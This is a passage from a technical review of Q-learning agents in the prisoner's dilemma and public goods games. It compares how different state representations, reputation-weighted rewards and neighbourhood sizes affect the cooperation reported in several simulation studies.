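That is twice the discount factor needed for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium. At b = 0.2, a pair with γ = 0.3 could sustain cooperation in theory but should spend more of its time defecting. Exploration raises the requirement to about 0.51 at ε = 0.1.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten starting tables each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored it by macro F1, on which a perfect prediction gets 1 and one that is always the same gets at most 0.5. The prediction scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on whether cooperative or uncooperative rules would dominate, and Grim hardly ever appeared.

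The label "cooperative" is generous because it includes lose-shift, under which a pair cooperates only half the time. When Meylahn and Schäfer looked at actions instead, the prediction scored about 0.95 for whether mutual defection would fill most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. They attribute the difference partly to pairs in which one player cooperates while the other defects. Exploration also makes it harder for mutual cooperation to fill most rounds. At ε = 0.2, two players who keep win-stay, lose-shift as their strategy both cooperate in only about 67% of rounds. The formula is therefore better at predicting when learners escape constant defection than how fully they cooperate.

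The main tests covered learning and exploration rates from 0.1 to 0.2 and discount factors up to 0.85. With slower learning and rarer exploration, the starting table could still affect the outcome after 200 million rounds. Ding and colleagues' pairs explored at a rate of 0.01 for far fewer rounds, so their results may depend partly on the starting tables. If the formula held at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, joint-state learners would mostly cooperate up to b ≈ 0.44, whereas own-action learners stopped at b ≈ 0.32. Nobody appears to have run that comparison.

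More information does provably help a different kind of learner. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players who form beliefs about how their opponents act, test those beliefs against what they observe, and experiment less when they expect to do well. In the long run, such players reach approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff among the players, with payoffs measured on a scale set by each player's exploration rule. Remembering more rounds can raise that lowest payoff but never reduces it. These players can abandon a whole rule as soon as it fails a test, whereas a Q-learner revises one entry at a time.

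### Cooperation with nothing to look up

Like a partner-action learner, a stateless learner ends up in the same row whichever action it takes, so it also credits defecting against a cooperator with 10.2. Even so, the spontaneous coupling described by Banchio and Mantegazza keeps bringing stateless learners back to cooperation, so they do not end in permanent defection.

This example follows one cycle in full, with b = 0.2, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. It starts after A and B have been cooperating for a long time. Both value cooperating at 10, and chance defections have raised A's value for defecting to 10.01 and B's to 9.95.

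| Round | A's action | B's action | A's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) | B's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10, 10.01 | 10, 9.95 |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 10, 10.03 | 9.88, 9.95 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 10, 9.93 | 9.88, 9.85 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 10, 9.93 | 9.88, 9.85 |

In round 1, A defects while B cooperates, and B's loss makes defecting look better to B. In round 2, both defect, earn nothing and lower the value they assign to defecting. A last updated its value for cooperating when B was also cooperating, and B has lowered its own after only one bad round. Cooperating therefore looks better to both, so they return to it together. A must then defect by chance three more times before defecting looks better to it again, which takes about 600 rounds.

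Partner-action learners lack this repair mechanism because they record the losses from mutual defection in a different row from the gains from exploitation. Knowing less about the partner seems to be an advantage here, because a stateless learner has only one row, where mutual defection lowers the same entry that exploitation had raised.

Banchio and Mantegazza derive a formula for the time spent cooperating by learners that start with identical values and learn in very small steps. At b = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the formula implies that cooperation is the preferred action about 99% of the time. In their simulations, learners with different starting values moved more erratically, but the formula still fitted reasonably well.

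### Retaliation without a rule

This cycle looks like reciprocity. A defects, B defects in response, and A goes back to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that the outcome is indistinguishable from that of players who deliberately reward and punish each other while observing each other imperfectly.

But B has defected in round 2 because one bad payoff happened to push its value for cooperating below its value for defecting, and it has no rule of retaliation. A returns to cooperating because defecting has just given it a bad payoff, not because it anticipates B's response. If B had kept cooperating, A would have gone on defecting.

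### When the cycle stops

Frequent exploration can end the cycle, because learners that often try cooperating while their partner is defecting discover that it pays badly. With the payoffs used here, Banchio and Mantegazza's condition for a cooperative cycle becomes

$$\epsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{b}{1+b}}$$

The limit on the exploration rate is about 0.59 at b = 0.2 and 0.29 at b = 1. Above the limit, learners that start with identical values always end up defecting. Below it, some starting values lead to cooperation and others to defection. Most simulations use exploration rates of 0.1 or less, so cooperation is usually possible by this standard. A stronger dilemma makes cooperation harder, and in the simulations, learners that stood to gain little from mutual cooperation learned to defect.

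Updating both values every round also ends the cycle. After mutual defection, the learner lowers the value it assigns to cooperating as well as to defecting, so the pair has no reason to return to cooperation.

The cycle can also end with time. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study stateless learners in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Without exploration, a pair can cooperate forever, so learners whose exploration fades may get stuck cooperating. With constant but very rare exploration, only mutual defection survives in the long run. Stray actions, occurring one at a time, can move a pair from any other resting point to the defecting state that Xu and Zhao identify, but a single stray action cannot move it out of that state. The method, called stochastic stability, finds where a system spends its time as random disturbances become ever rarer.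 According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov had already applied it to the prisoner's dilemma for any learning rate, in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (2024). They extend it to games with more actions and to learners that value future payoffs.

This result is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's because the two concern different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps shrink towards zero, so luck averages out. Xu and Zhao keep the steps at a fixed size, so an unlucky sequence long enough to destroy cooperation eventually occurs. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how this happens. Its stateless learners alternate between cooperative phases and disorganised ones, in which they value the two actions almost equally. If a disorganised phase lasts too long, both values sink and the pair becomes trapped in defection. As with own-action learners, the pair escapes only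 if both experiment with cooperation at the same time.

Cooperation can take a very long time to finally collapse. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, this time grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor γ rose. They compare the process to a random walk, because exploration keeps restoring the overly high values that mutual losses have just lowered. A simulation at γ = 0.9 may therefore show steady cooperation that would eventually collapse.

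### The four kinds of state side by side

In the table below, only the results for own-action and partner-action states can be strictly ranked, because they come from the same experiment, by Zheng and colleagues. A dagger marks results from other settings. Of these, the setting used by Ding and colleagues is the most similar, with the same payoffs and final exploration rate but different starting tables and far fewer rounds. The others differ in payoffs, exploration rate or learning algorithm.

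| State | Deterministic rules it can represent | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | What pairs of learners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-action | Always cooperate, always defect, repeat, alternate | No | Cooperation near 1 up to b ≈ 0.22, dependent on the start up to b ≈ 0.32, then near 0 |
| Partner-action | Always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its opposite | With mistakes, only at γ = b/(1 + b) exactly | Cooperation unstable at small b and absent at b = 0.2 |
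| Joint | All 16 memory-one rules | Yes, through win-stay, lose-shift if γ > b | High cooperation at b = 0.2 with low α and high γ (Ding and colleagues)†; over 80% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift (Barfuss and Meylahn)† |
| None | Always cooperate, always defect | No | Cycles with cooperation most of the time (Banchio and Mantegazza)†; defection in the very long run (Xu and Zhao)† |

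## Do neighbour-aware learners cooperate more on lattices and in groups?

Most of the support for neighbour-aware learning comes from two 2024 models of the public goods game, one by Zheng and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. In both, Q-learners that observe their surroundings start to cooperate at much lower synergy factors than agents that imitate their neighbours. Neither study included Q-learners that see only their own last action, so the gain may come from something other than observation.

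### Watching for a majority

Zheng and colleagues put 10,000 agents on a square lattice. Each agent's table has three rows, for when most of its four neighbours cooperated, most defected, or they split evenly. The table does not record the agent's own last action. Each agent learns only from the group it starts.

Cooperation appears among the Q-learners once r exceeds about 3.29. For imitators that use the Fermi rule, the threshold is about 4.59, or 4.80 if they all update at once, as the Q-learners do. At r = 4.59 there is hardly a dilemma left, because a contributor loses 0.08 and gives its four neighbours a total of 3.67, about 45 times as much. At r = 3.29 it loses 0.34 and gives them 2.63, a little under eight times as much.

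Among imitators, contributors survive in clusters. Among the learners, the share of contributors starts at about half, declines and then levels off. The remaining contributors are spread evenly over the lattice, so network reciprocity does not explain the learners' cooperation.

Zheng and colleagues look for the explanation in the agents' tables. In the long run, most agents are in the row for a free-riding majority, which covers having either no contributing neighbours or one. At r = 3.32, an agent with no contributing neighbours loses 0.34 by contributing and gets 0 by free-riding. An agent with one contributing neighbour nets 0.33 by contributing and 0.66 by free-riding. According to Zheng and colleagues, free-riding when one neighbour contributes leads back to having no contributing neighbours, and agents that value future payoffs learn to contribute to avoid this. In a typical agent's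 table, free-riding has the higher value most of the time, but contributing overtakes it from time to time, more often at r = 3.4.

Foresight cannot be the whole explanation, because both actions lead to the same next row, as they do for partner-action learners in pairs. Every update therefore favours defection, here by 1 − r/5, or about 0.34.

These agents may cooperate partly because their table is too coarse to distinguish some situations. Suppose an agent exploits its only contributing neighbour until that neighbour stops contributing. The agent is still in the same row, so the payoffs of 0 that follow lower the same entry that exploitation had raised. The entry for contributing keeps its older value and eventually becomes the higher of the two. Stateless learners in pairs return to cooperation in this way, and the same may happen here.

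Zheng and colleagues also let agents opt out of the game for a fixed income of 1, and cooperation then began at r ≈ 2.02. Most of the drop in the threshold comes from the rules of this version, in which only participants share the pool. A contributor with no free-riders in its group therefore nets r − 1, which is more than the fixed income when r exceeds 2. This is true even if all its neighbours have opted out, because it gets back its own contribution multiplied by r.

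In a typical run, many agents opt out early, which leaves free-riders with no one to exploit. Once free-riders are rare, contributing earns a higher payoff than opting out. However, cooperation falls as the synergy factor r rises from 2.13 to 2.50, because free-riding becomes about as attractive as opting out and agents waver between the two. The study includes no imitators who can opt out, so the threshold of 2.02 cannot be compared with one for imitators.

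### Taking turns in a group

Li and colleagues gave agents more information and let them contribute in one group while free-riding in another. Their agents play on a hypergraph, a network whose links join whole groups instead of pairs. Each agent forms a group with its four lattice neighbours and also belongs to the group each neighbour forms, making five in all. In each group, it bases its choice on its own last action there and how many others contributed.

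Cooperation starts at a reduced synergy factor of about 0.534 (r ≈ 2.67), compared with 0.96 for imitators, and rises steeply again near 0.803. Agents free-ride almost regardless of the previous round when the factor is just below 0.534, but just above it, a free-rider that saw one other member contribute will contribute in the next round, and the two begin to take turns contributing.

A short calculation gives the threshold. Write r̂ for the reduced synergy factor. An agent that contributes alone nets r̂ − 1, which is negative. In the next round the other member contributes and the agent collects r̂. Taking turns is better than a group in which nobody contributes if

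$$(\hat r - 1) + \gamma\,\hat r > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat r > \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.526. Li and colleagues' full formula includes exploration and gives 0.531 at ε = 0.01, very close to the simulated value. More patient agents need a smaller synergy factor, and more exploration raises the threshold.

Agents may not need to observe one another to do this. "Alternate" is one of the four rules that an own-action table can hold, and two agents that alternate out of step produce the same sequence. Observation might help them to settle into this pattern, or to stop when the other agent stops alternating. Li and colleagues conclude from their agents' behaviour that attention to one's *own* past action is essential for promoting cooperation.

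Between the two thresholds, agents form a chessboard pattern of higher and lower contributors. At r̂ = 0.72, agents on squares of one colour contribute in 36% of the games they start, and agents on the other colour in 58%. The pattern appears only in averages over very many rounds. A lattice with an odd number of sites per side cannot hold a complete chessboard, because its edges wrap around. By comparing odd and even lattices, Li and colleagues infer that the pattern raises cooperation when r̂ is below 0.803 and lowers it when r̂ is above that value.

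Chessboard patterns are more typical of games in which it pays to differ from one's neighbours. In the minority game, for example, an odd number of players each choose one of two options, and those who chose the less popular one win. A player who can predict which option will be more popular gains by choosing the other, which also evens out the split. Information about others can therefore help both the player and the group, if the players do not all react in the same way. In a social dilemma, these interests conflict, because an agent that predicts its neighbours perfectly still earns more in that round by defecting.

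### Why imitation is the wrong baseline

In both studies, the Q-learners and the imitators differ in much more than what they observe. The Q-learners remember past payoffs, take future ones into account and keep separate values for separate situations, while the imitators do none of this. Any of these differences could lower the threshold. In the older comparison by Wang, Szalay and colleagues, imitators given a long memory and some randomness matched Q-learners over much of the range.

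The imitators are also neighbour-aware, since they observe a neighbour's action and payoff. Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners observe only which action was in the majority. The Q-learners had less social information but cooperated more, so the result is weak evidence that social information promotes cooperation.

Two features of the hypergraph model widen the gap further. Li and colleagues' imitators take the same action in all five of their groups, whereas the Q-learners choose separately for each, so they can respond to free-riding in one group without hurting the members of the other four. Also, only the agent that starts a group learns from it. The other members act on what they have learned in their own groups, so being exploited in another agent's group does not change their Q-tables. This may protect reciprocity from the losses that erode it in pairwise games.

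Zheng and colleagues note that earlier self-regarding models of the public goods game added other features, such as empty sites or rewards, which left no result from a plain model to use as a benchmark. Li and colleagues note that self-regarding learners in earlier work showed only one sharp rise in cooperation, while their own learners show two. But the earlier learners played in other settings, and the number of rises does not show which learners cooperate more at a given synergy factor.

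Zheng and colleagues could easily have added a suitable control by replacing the three rows of their table with two, "I contributed" and "I did not", without changing the lattice, the game or the learning rule.

### Neighbour-aware learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Two lattice studies of the prisoner's dilemma report baseline results for neighbour-aware Q-learners with no added mechanism. In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), each agent's state is the number of cooperators, from 0 to 5, among itself and its four neighbours. The cooperation level was about 0.47 at b = 0.1, and all agents defected from b ≈ 0.18 upwards.

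Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, kept the agent's own action separate from the number of cooperating neighbours, so their table has ten rows instead of six. With the same learning parameters and the same b, cooperation reached only about 0.29. The larger table contains all the information in the smaller one, so the extra information did not help here. Sheng and colleagues add up an agent's four payoffs where Zhao and colleagues average them, but this only rescales the values, apart from the random starting values. The lower figure may also reflect slower learning in the larger table.

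These cooperation levels are modest. At b = 0.1, the learners defect more than half the time, even though a neighbour gains 11 times what a cooperator gives up. Own-action learners in pairs stayed close to full cooperation up to b ≈ 0.22. Comparing pairs with a lattice cannot establish which state is better, but the results do not suggest an advantage for agents that watch their neighbours.

Both studies also mixed the learners with agents that follow a fixed neighbour-aware rule. In Sheng and colleagues' model, a tit-for-tat player picks a random neighbour each round and repeats that neighbour's last action. A population of only these players stays at about half cooperation, where it began. But when tit-for-tat players make up more than about 80% of the population and Q-learners the rest, almost everyone cooperates, which is more cooperation than either type reaches alone.

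This fits repeated-game theory, because a learner among tit-for-tat players has something to lose by defecting, although it sees no more than before.

A fixed rule of this kind can also destroy cooperation. Zhao and colleagues added conditional cooperators, which cooperate if at least a certain number of their four neighbours did so last time. The effect depended on that number:

| Cooperating neighbours required | Effect of adding conditional cooperators at b = 0.1 | A population of conditional cooperators only |
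|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Cooperation rises | Everyone cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperation rises until they make up about 30%, then falls | Nobody cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperation falls | Nobody cooperates |

The last column assumes that half the agents cooperate at the start. With a requirement of 3, a few conditional cooperators give nearby learners a reason to cooperate, because a learner's cooperation can be enough to meet the requirement. When conditional cooperators are common, they mostly face one another, see too little cooperation and all defect, so the learners have no one they can induce to cooperate.

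Zhao and colleagues also tested agents that switch randomly between the two modes from round to round. With a requirement of 3, cooperation dropped abruptly from about 0.75 to 0.25 when agents spent a third of their time as conditional cooperators, and vanished when that share reached about 41%. All these conditional cooperators pay equal attention to their neighbours, so the outcome depends on how much cooperation they require before they join in.

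### Self-regarding learners on the lattice

Own-action states remain common in lattice models, usually in studies of reputation. Three recent papers use them, and in all three the agents cooperate little when reputation plays no part in what they learn from. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* finds low cooperation and unstable clusters in the weak prisoner's dilemma. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, find much the same in that game. In the public goods game, Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, find almost complete defection at r = 2. (Double Q-learning keeps two tables and uses each to check the other, so that lucky payoffs inflate the estimates less.)

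Read next to the neighbour-aware models, these results seem to support the common assumption. But the two groups of studies differ in nearly every setting that matters:

| Model | What the rows record | α | γ | Rounds before or during measurement | Cooperation without additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Majority among neighbours | 0.1 | 0.9 | Until stable | Starts at r ≈ 3.29 |
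| Li and colleagues (hypergraph) | Own action and number of other contributors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 billion | Starts at r ≈ 2.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cooperators among self and neighbours | 0.1 | 0.9 | At least 1 million | 0.47 at b = 0.1, none from b ≈ 0.18 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Own action and number of cooperating neighbours | 0.1 | 0.9 | Until stable | 0.29 at b = 0.1 |
| *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* | Own action | 0.1 | 0.95 | 100,000 | Low (weak dilemma) |
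| Xie and Szolnoki | Own action | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10,000 | Near 0 at r = 2 |
| Li and colleagues (reputation) | Own action | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100,000 | Low (weak dilemma) |

Two of the three self-regarding models use a learning rate of 0.8. In pairs, own-action learners cooperated mostly when the learning rate was low, and joint-state learners almost never cooperated when it was very high. The high learning rate could therefore cause the defection in the two self-regarding models that use it, regardless of what their agents observed.

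Another problem is that runs of 10,000 to 100,000 rounds may stop too early. Own-action learners in pairs were slow to escape mutual defection, in an experiment that ran for 300 million rounds. On a large lattice, two neighbours somewhere will often cooperate by chance in the same round, but each agent still has to relearn slowly afterwards.

The neighbour-aware learners of Zheng and colleagues and of Li and colleagues also do not cooperate at a synergy factor of r = 2, so Xie and Szolnoki's result at that value does not count against own-action states in particular.

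Own-action learners could nevertheless plausibly do worse on a lattice than in pairs, because their cooperation in pairs depends on a quick response to exploitation. At b = 0.2, one defection by a partner lowers a cooperator's value for cooperating from 10 to 9.88, but on a lattice one defecting neighbour out of four lowers it only to 9.97. The cooperator therefore responds more slowly on a lattice, and when it does defect, it also harms the three neighbours that cooperated. An agent that sees only how many neighbours cooperated also harms them when it retaliates, because it cannot defect against one neighbour alone.

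### How much reputation adds

Self-regarding learners cooperate readily once reputation enters the reward. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, an agent's reputation rises by one point when it cooperates and falls by one when it defects, on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent learns from a weighted average of its payoff and its reputation. Agents cooperate more as reputation gets more weight, except when they learn extremely slowly or barely discount the future. This is to be expected, because at full weight the game's payoffs no longer count and an agent gets a higher reward by cooperating, whatever its neighbours do.

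In Xie and Szolnoki's model, reputation runs from 1 to 10, and contributors invest more in groups that have a reputable organiser and many other contributors. If r = 2 and everyone contributes and has a reputation of 10, an agent nets 1 from each of its five groups. If it withholds its contributions, the others cut theirs from 1 to 0.8, and the agent gets 1.28 per group, a gain of 1.4 in total. With a weight of 0.3 on reputation and 0.7 on payoffs, this gain adds about 1 to the agent's weighted total. But if the agent keeps defecting, its reputation falls towards 1, which eventually lowers that total by 2.7 per round. In the simulations, nearly everyone defected when reputation had no weight, and most agents cooperated when its weight was 0.3.

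This high level of cooperation occurs at a reduced synergy factor of 0.4, below the value needed in either neighbour-aware public goods model. An own-action state therefore does not prevent cooperation when the reward is suitable. This does not show that such a state is better, because the investment rule also weakens the dilemma. By the same arithmetic, when everyone else contributes and all reputations are equal, withholding no longer gives a higher payoff once r exceeds about 2.78. That may be why low cooperation disappeared from all the reputation settings that Xie and Szolnoki mapped at r = 3.

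In the model of Li, Zhu and colleagues, cooperation is low when reputation has little weight in the reward, settles near 0.6 at moderate weights and becomes almost complete at full weight. At moderate weights, cooperators with good reputations and defectors with bad ones form a chessboard pattern. These agents observe only their own last action, so the pattern can form without agents observing one another.

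In their model, neighbours also affect how often an agent explores, even if reputation is absent from the reward. An agent explores more when its reputation is below its neighbours' average and less when it is above. This raised cooperation compared with a fixed exploration rate. Part of the effect is probably mechanical, because the rule makes defectors cooperate at random more often and cooperators defect at random less often, without any agent learning to respond to a neighbour. With a baseline rate of 0.02 and the strongest bias, an agent with no reputation whose neighbours have perfect reputations explores in 39% of rounds, so it cooperates by chance in about 20%. An agent with a perfect reputation whose neighbours have none explores in only 0.1% of rounds, so it hardly ever defects by accident.

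The clearest evidence on rewards comes from the neighbour-aware model in *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same six-row state, payoffs and learning parameters as the 2025 study of conditional cooperators, but each agent's reward mixes its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff. The weight w on the neighbours' payoff equals the neighbours' average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone could end up cooperating for b up to 0.42, and near b = 0.47 the population ended in either high cooperation or full defection, depending on its starting state. When agents learned only from their own payoffs, cooperation had disappeared by b ≈ 0.18.

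The agents observed the same thing in both studies, so the difference must come from the reward. Cooperating costs an agent b on average and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. Cooperation therefore brings a higher reward at once if

$$w > \frac{4b}{1+5b}$$

At b = 0.2, a weight of 0.4 is enough. In an established cluster of cooperators, reputations are close to 1, so agents almost ignore their own payoffs and no longer face a dilemma.

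Zhao and colleagues present reputation as information that shapes learning without directly rewarding cooperation. But their agents' states do not include a neighbour's reputation, so the agents cannot act on it. Reputation affects them only as a weight in the reward, so the model represents caring about neighbours rather than observing them.

In their survey of earlier work, Zheng and colleagues mention a 2021 study of local and global stimuli by Jia and colleagues, in which "global" players were decisive for cooperation among reinforcement learners. They also mention a study in which Lévy noise, random disturbances with occasional very large jumps, helped such learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the stimulus alters what an agent learns from, and adding noise alters how reliably it learns, so neither result isolates the effect of a neighbour-aware state.

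### A fairer comparison

The experiment with three pairs of learners is a good model for a lattice test. Every agent would play the same game on the same lattice, learn from its own plain payoff and use the same values of α, γ and ε. Only the rows of the table would differ between populations. The table would have either a single row or separate rows for the agent's own last action, the number of cooperating neighbours, or both. None of the public goods and reputation studies above makes this comparison.

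Such a test would need one more population, because agents with larger tables learn more slowly. These agents would have the same ten rows as the joint-state learners, but would observe the number of cooperators in a distant part of the lattice instead of among their own neighbours. If they did as badly as the joint-state learners, the size of the table would explain the result. If the joint-state learners did better, the difference would be due to the information about their own neighbours.

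The runs would have to be long, probably many millions of rounds, and start from both cooperative and defecting tables, since own-action learners in pairs were slow to begin cooperating and their behaviour sometimes depended on where they started. Each run could also be repeated with agents that change places at random after every round. If an advantage vanished under this shuffling, it would come from lasting relations between neighbours, such as clusters or reciprocity. Otherwise, it would have to come from how the agents learn.

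The results from pairs suggest that agents that see only their neighbours' actions would do worst and that agents that see both might do best. The lattice could change that order, because a count of cooperating neighbours combines the actions of four agents, each of which also responds to three others.

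## How many neighbours should an agent observe?

Ku and colleagues tested how the number of neighbours an agent observes affects cooperation. They put 2,500 Q-learners on a 50 × 50 lattice, gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours, and found that cooperation peaked at three. They conclude that agents cooperate best with a moderate amount of information.

An agent with up to four neighbours draws them at random from the four nearest sites. An agent with five to eight has all four nearest and draws the others from the four diagonal sites. An agent with nine to twelve has all eight of these and draws the rest from slightly further away. An agent's state is the number of its neighbours that cooperated last time, so an agent with k neighbours has k + 1 rows in its table. It plays the prisoner's dilemma with these same neighbours, at b = 0.1, and learns from its average payoff. The settings are the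 usual α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Each run lasts 2 million rounds, and the results use only the last 10,000.

Ku and colleagues repeated the experiment on scale-free networks, where the number of neighbours varies from agent to agent. Agents with four neighbours cooperated most, and the hubs hardly cooperated.

### How long agents keep cooperating

The number of neighbours also affected how long agents stayed with one action:

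| Neighbours | Average run of cooperation | Average run of defection | Share of rounds in which an agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far shorter than the runs of defection | Very long | About 0.02 |
| 2 | About 8 rounds | About 20 rounds | About 0.09 |
| 3 | About 6 rounds | About 15 rounds | Roughly 0.1 (implied by the durations) |
| 12 | 1 round | Roughly 13 rounds (implied by the switching rate) | 0.14 |

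Ku and colleagues attribute the rare cooperation of agents with one neighbour to exploration alone, although exploration at ε = 0.01 should produce only about half the observed switches. With two or three neighbours, agents keep to one action for several rounds at a time. With twelve, they cooperate for a single round before defecting again, far more often than exploration would cause.

Even the best neighbourhood size produces little cooperation. Judging from runs of 6 and 15 rounds, agents with three neighbours cooperate roughly 29% of the time, compared with about 7% for agents with twelve. With three or four neighbours, the average agent values defecting above cooperating in every row of its table, including the row where all its neighbours cooperated. The share of agents that prefer to cooperate rises with the fraction of neighbours that cooperated, and in almost every row it is slightly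 higher with three neighbours than with any other number.

The general preference for defection is to be expected, because each update favours defection by b, as it does for partner-action learners in pairs.

Cooperation also depends on the discount factor, and was negligible at γ = 0.7 or below for every number of neighbours. Ku and colleagues attribute this to cooperation requiring agents to take a long view. But since both actions lead to the same row, valuing that row more highly cannot make cooperating the better choice in any single update. A high γ must work less directly, perhaps by increasing the differences in value between rows, so that the entries fluctuate more and the value of cooperating overtakes that of defecting more often.

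### Too little information and too large a table

Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a compromise between having enough information and being able to learn from it. With one neighbour, an agent's table is easy to learn but gives it too little information to find opportunities for reciprocity, so it settles on defection. With twelve, the table has so many rows that the agent never finishes learning what to do in them, and its behaviour remains close to random.

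The second half of this explanation is doubtful because rows that almost never come up cannot have much effect on how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent has twelve neighbours that each cooperate independently in 7% of rounds. It would see eight or more of them cooperate less than once in 2 million rounds, so five of its thirteen rows would be almost unused. Over the same number of rounds, the row for no cooperating neighbours would come up more than 800,000 times, and the row for three nearly 80,000 times. If the agent still has not learned what to do in those two cases, the reason is probably not too few visits. It may be that its neighbours keep changing their behaviour.

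There is some evidence that learning was incomplete. Raising the learning rate α reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, as one would expect if agents with large tables need to learn more from each visit. However, a higher α makes every entry fluctuate more, which could make agents that mostly defect cooperate more often by accident. Longer runs would be a better test. If agents with twelve neighbours just need more time, their cooperation should keep rising after 2 million rounds.

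Larger tables do not always reduce cooperation either. In the study by Wang, Li and Ma, a longer memory helped only the learners that recorded both players' actions, even though their tables grow faster. Recording both players' actions over n rounds takes 4ⁿ rows, compared with 2ⁿ for an uncompressed record of the partner's actions alone.

Ku and colleagues support their explanation with a "semi-analytic" theory, which combines a calculation with measurements from the simulations:

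1. For each row s, they measure the fraction of agents that prefer to cooperate there. Call it $c_s$.
2. Allowing for exploration, an agent in that row cooperates with probability $p_s = (1-\varepsilon)c_s + \varepsilon/2$.
3. They assume that all the agent's neighbours are in the same row as the agent and choose independently. The number of cooperators it sees next, s′, then follows a binomial distribution:

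$$P(s \to s') = \binom{k}{s'}\,p_s^{\,s'}\,(1-p_s)^{k-s'}$$

4. These probabilities determine how often each row comes up in the long run. Averaging $p_s$ over the rows gives the cooperation level.

The theory reproduces how cooperation rises and then falls as the neighbourhood grows. It matches the simulations perfectly for one neighbour and fairly well for large neighbourhoods, but less well for two, three or four neighbours.

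The theory takes the agents' preferences from the simulations, so it cannot explain why agents with three neighbours are the most willing to cooperate. It shows only that these preferences roughly account for the cooperation level. The theory fits poorly around the peak, and Ku and colleagues attribute this to correlations between neighbouring agents' actions, which the theory leaves out. They find no obvious spatial patterns among the agents, but the correlations suggest that local relationships matter most where cooperation is highest.

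### What else changes with the number of neighbours

Ku and colleagues treat the number of neighbours as a measure of information, but in their model it is also the number of partners. An agent with more neighbours plays more games, averages its payoff over those games and has a larger table.

The averaging alone could weaken cooperation. Cooperating lowers an agent's average payoff by b = 0.1, however many neighbours it has. If one of its k neighbours stops cooperating, its average payoff falls by 1.1/k, which is 1.1 with one neighbour, 0.37 with three and 0.09 with twelve. Discounted at γ = 0.9, one round of retaliation by a single neighbour outweighs the agent's gain from defecting if it has nine neighbours or fewer. With ten or more, at least two neighbours have to retaliate to outweigh that gain, and each of them has seen its count of cooperators drop by only one. Any retaliation therefore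 lowers an agent's payoff less in a large neighbourhood, even if its table is no harder to learn.

Hubs face an extreme version of this problem. If a hub with 50 neighbours defects for one round, at least six of them must retaliate for it to lose more than it gained. This could explain why hubs defect, even if too much information is not a cause.

Ku and colleagues contrast their defecting hubs with the cooperative hubs of imitation models, but the two kinds of model also calculate payoffs differently. Cooperative hubs succeed under imitation because they add up payoffs from many games. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) compared added and averaged payoffs among 5,000 imitators that all began as defectors and occasionally changed their action at random. Cooperation spread much further when agents added up their payoffs. Averaging removed the hubs'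 advantage, and agents with few neighbours played a larger part in spreading cooperation. Most of these simulations used the weak dilemma, but adding payoffs also helped in a version with the same payoffs as Ku and colleagues' game. A fair comparison with Q-learners would therefore use imitators with averaged payoffs.

### Are the links mutual?

As Ku and colleagues describe the lattice, each agent selects its neighbours at random, and a selected neighbour need not select it in return. If agents choose independently, many links run only one way.

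On this reading, 25% of links are mutual with one neighbour, 50% with two, 75% with three, 100% with four and at least 83% with more than four. Most agents with a single neighbour would then have no chance of reciprocity, because that neighbour neither sees nor is affected by what they do. This could explain their persistent defection better than a lack of information. Zheng and colleagues found that partner-action learners in mutual pairs sometimes cooperated at small b, though in much longer runs.

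One-way links cannot explain the whole curve. Cooperation falls between three and four neighbours, just as the last one-way links disappear. In scale-free networks, where links are normally mutual, agents with four neighbours also cooperated more than those with two. But this comparison is confounded too, because agents with few links in such a network are often linked to a hub, and hubs defect.

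### Separating partners from information

Other experiments keep the information constant and change the number of partners. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) uses 32 agents that learn with small neural networks instead of tables. Each agent plays with one randomly chosen neighbour at a time and sees only that opponent's last action, however many neighbours it has. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 5, equivalent to b = 0.25.

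Agents with more neighbours still defected more. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the probability of each possible link exceeded 0.2, which gives an agent about six neighbours on average. Cooperation can therefore decline without a growing table or an average over more games. This may be because an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same one twice in a row, so a neighbour it has just exploited has little chance to respond.

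The shape of the network also mattered. Son and colleagues started from a regular network with four links per agent and redirected some links at random. This kept the average number of neighbours at four but shortened the paths between agents, and mutual defection increased.

They also ran an experiment that varied the information agents had but kept the set of possible partners the same. Each agent could choose its partner from the whole population, and in some runs it also learned the partner's identity. When agents saw only one past action, knowing identities reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. It let defectors pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation was above 50% even with identities, and was no longer clearly different from the runs without them.

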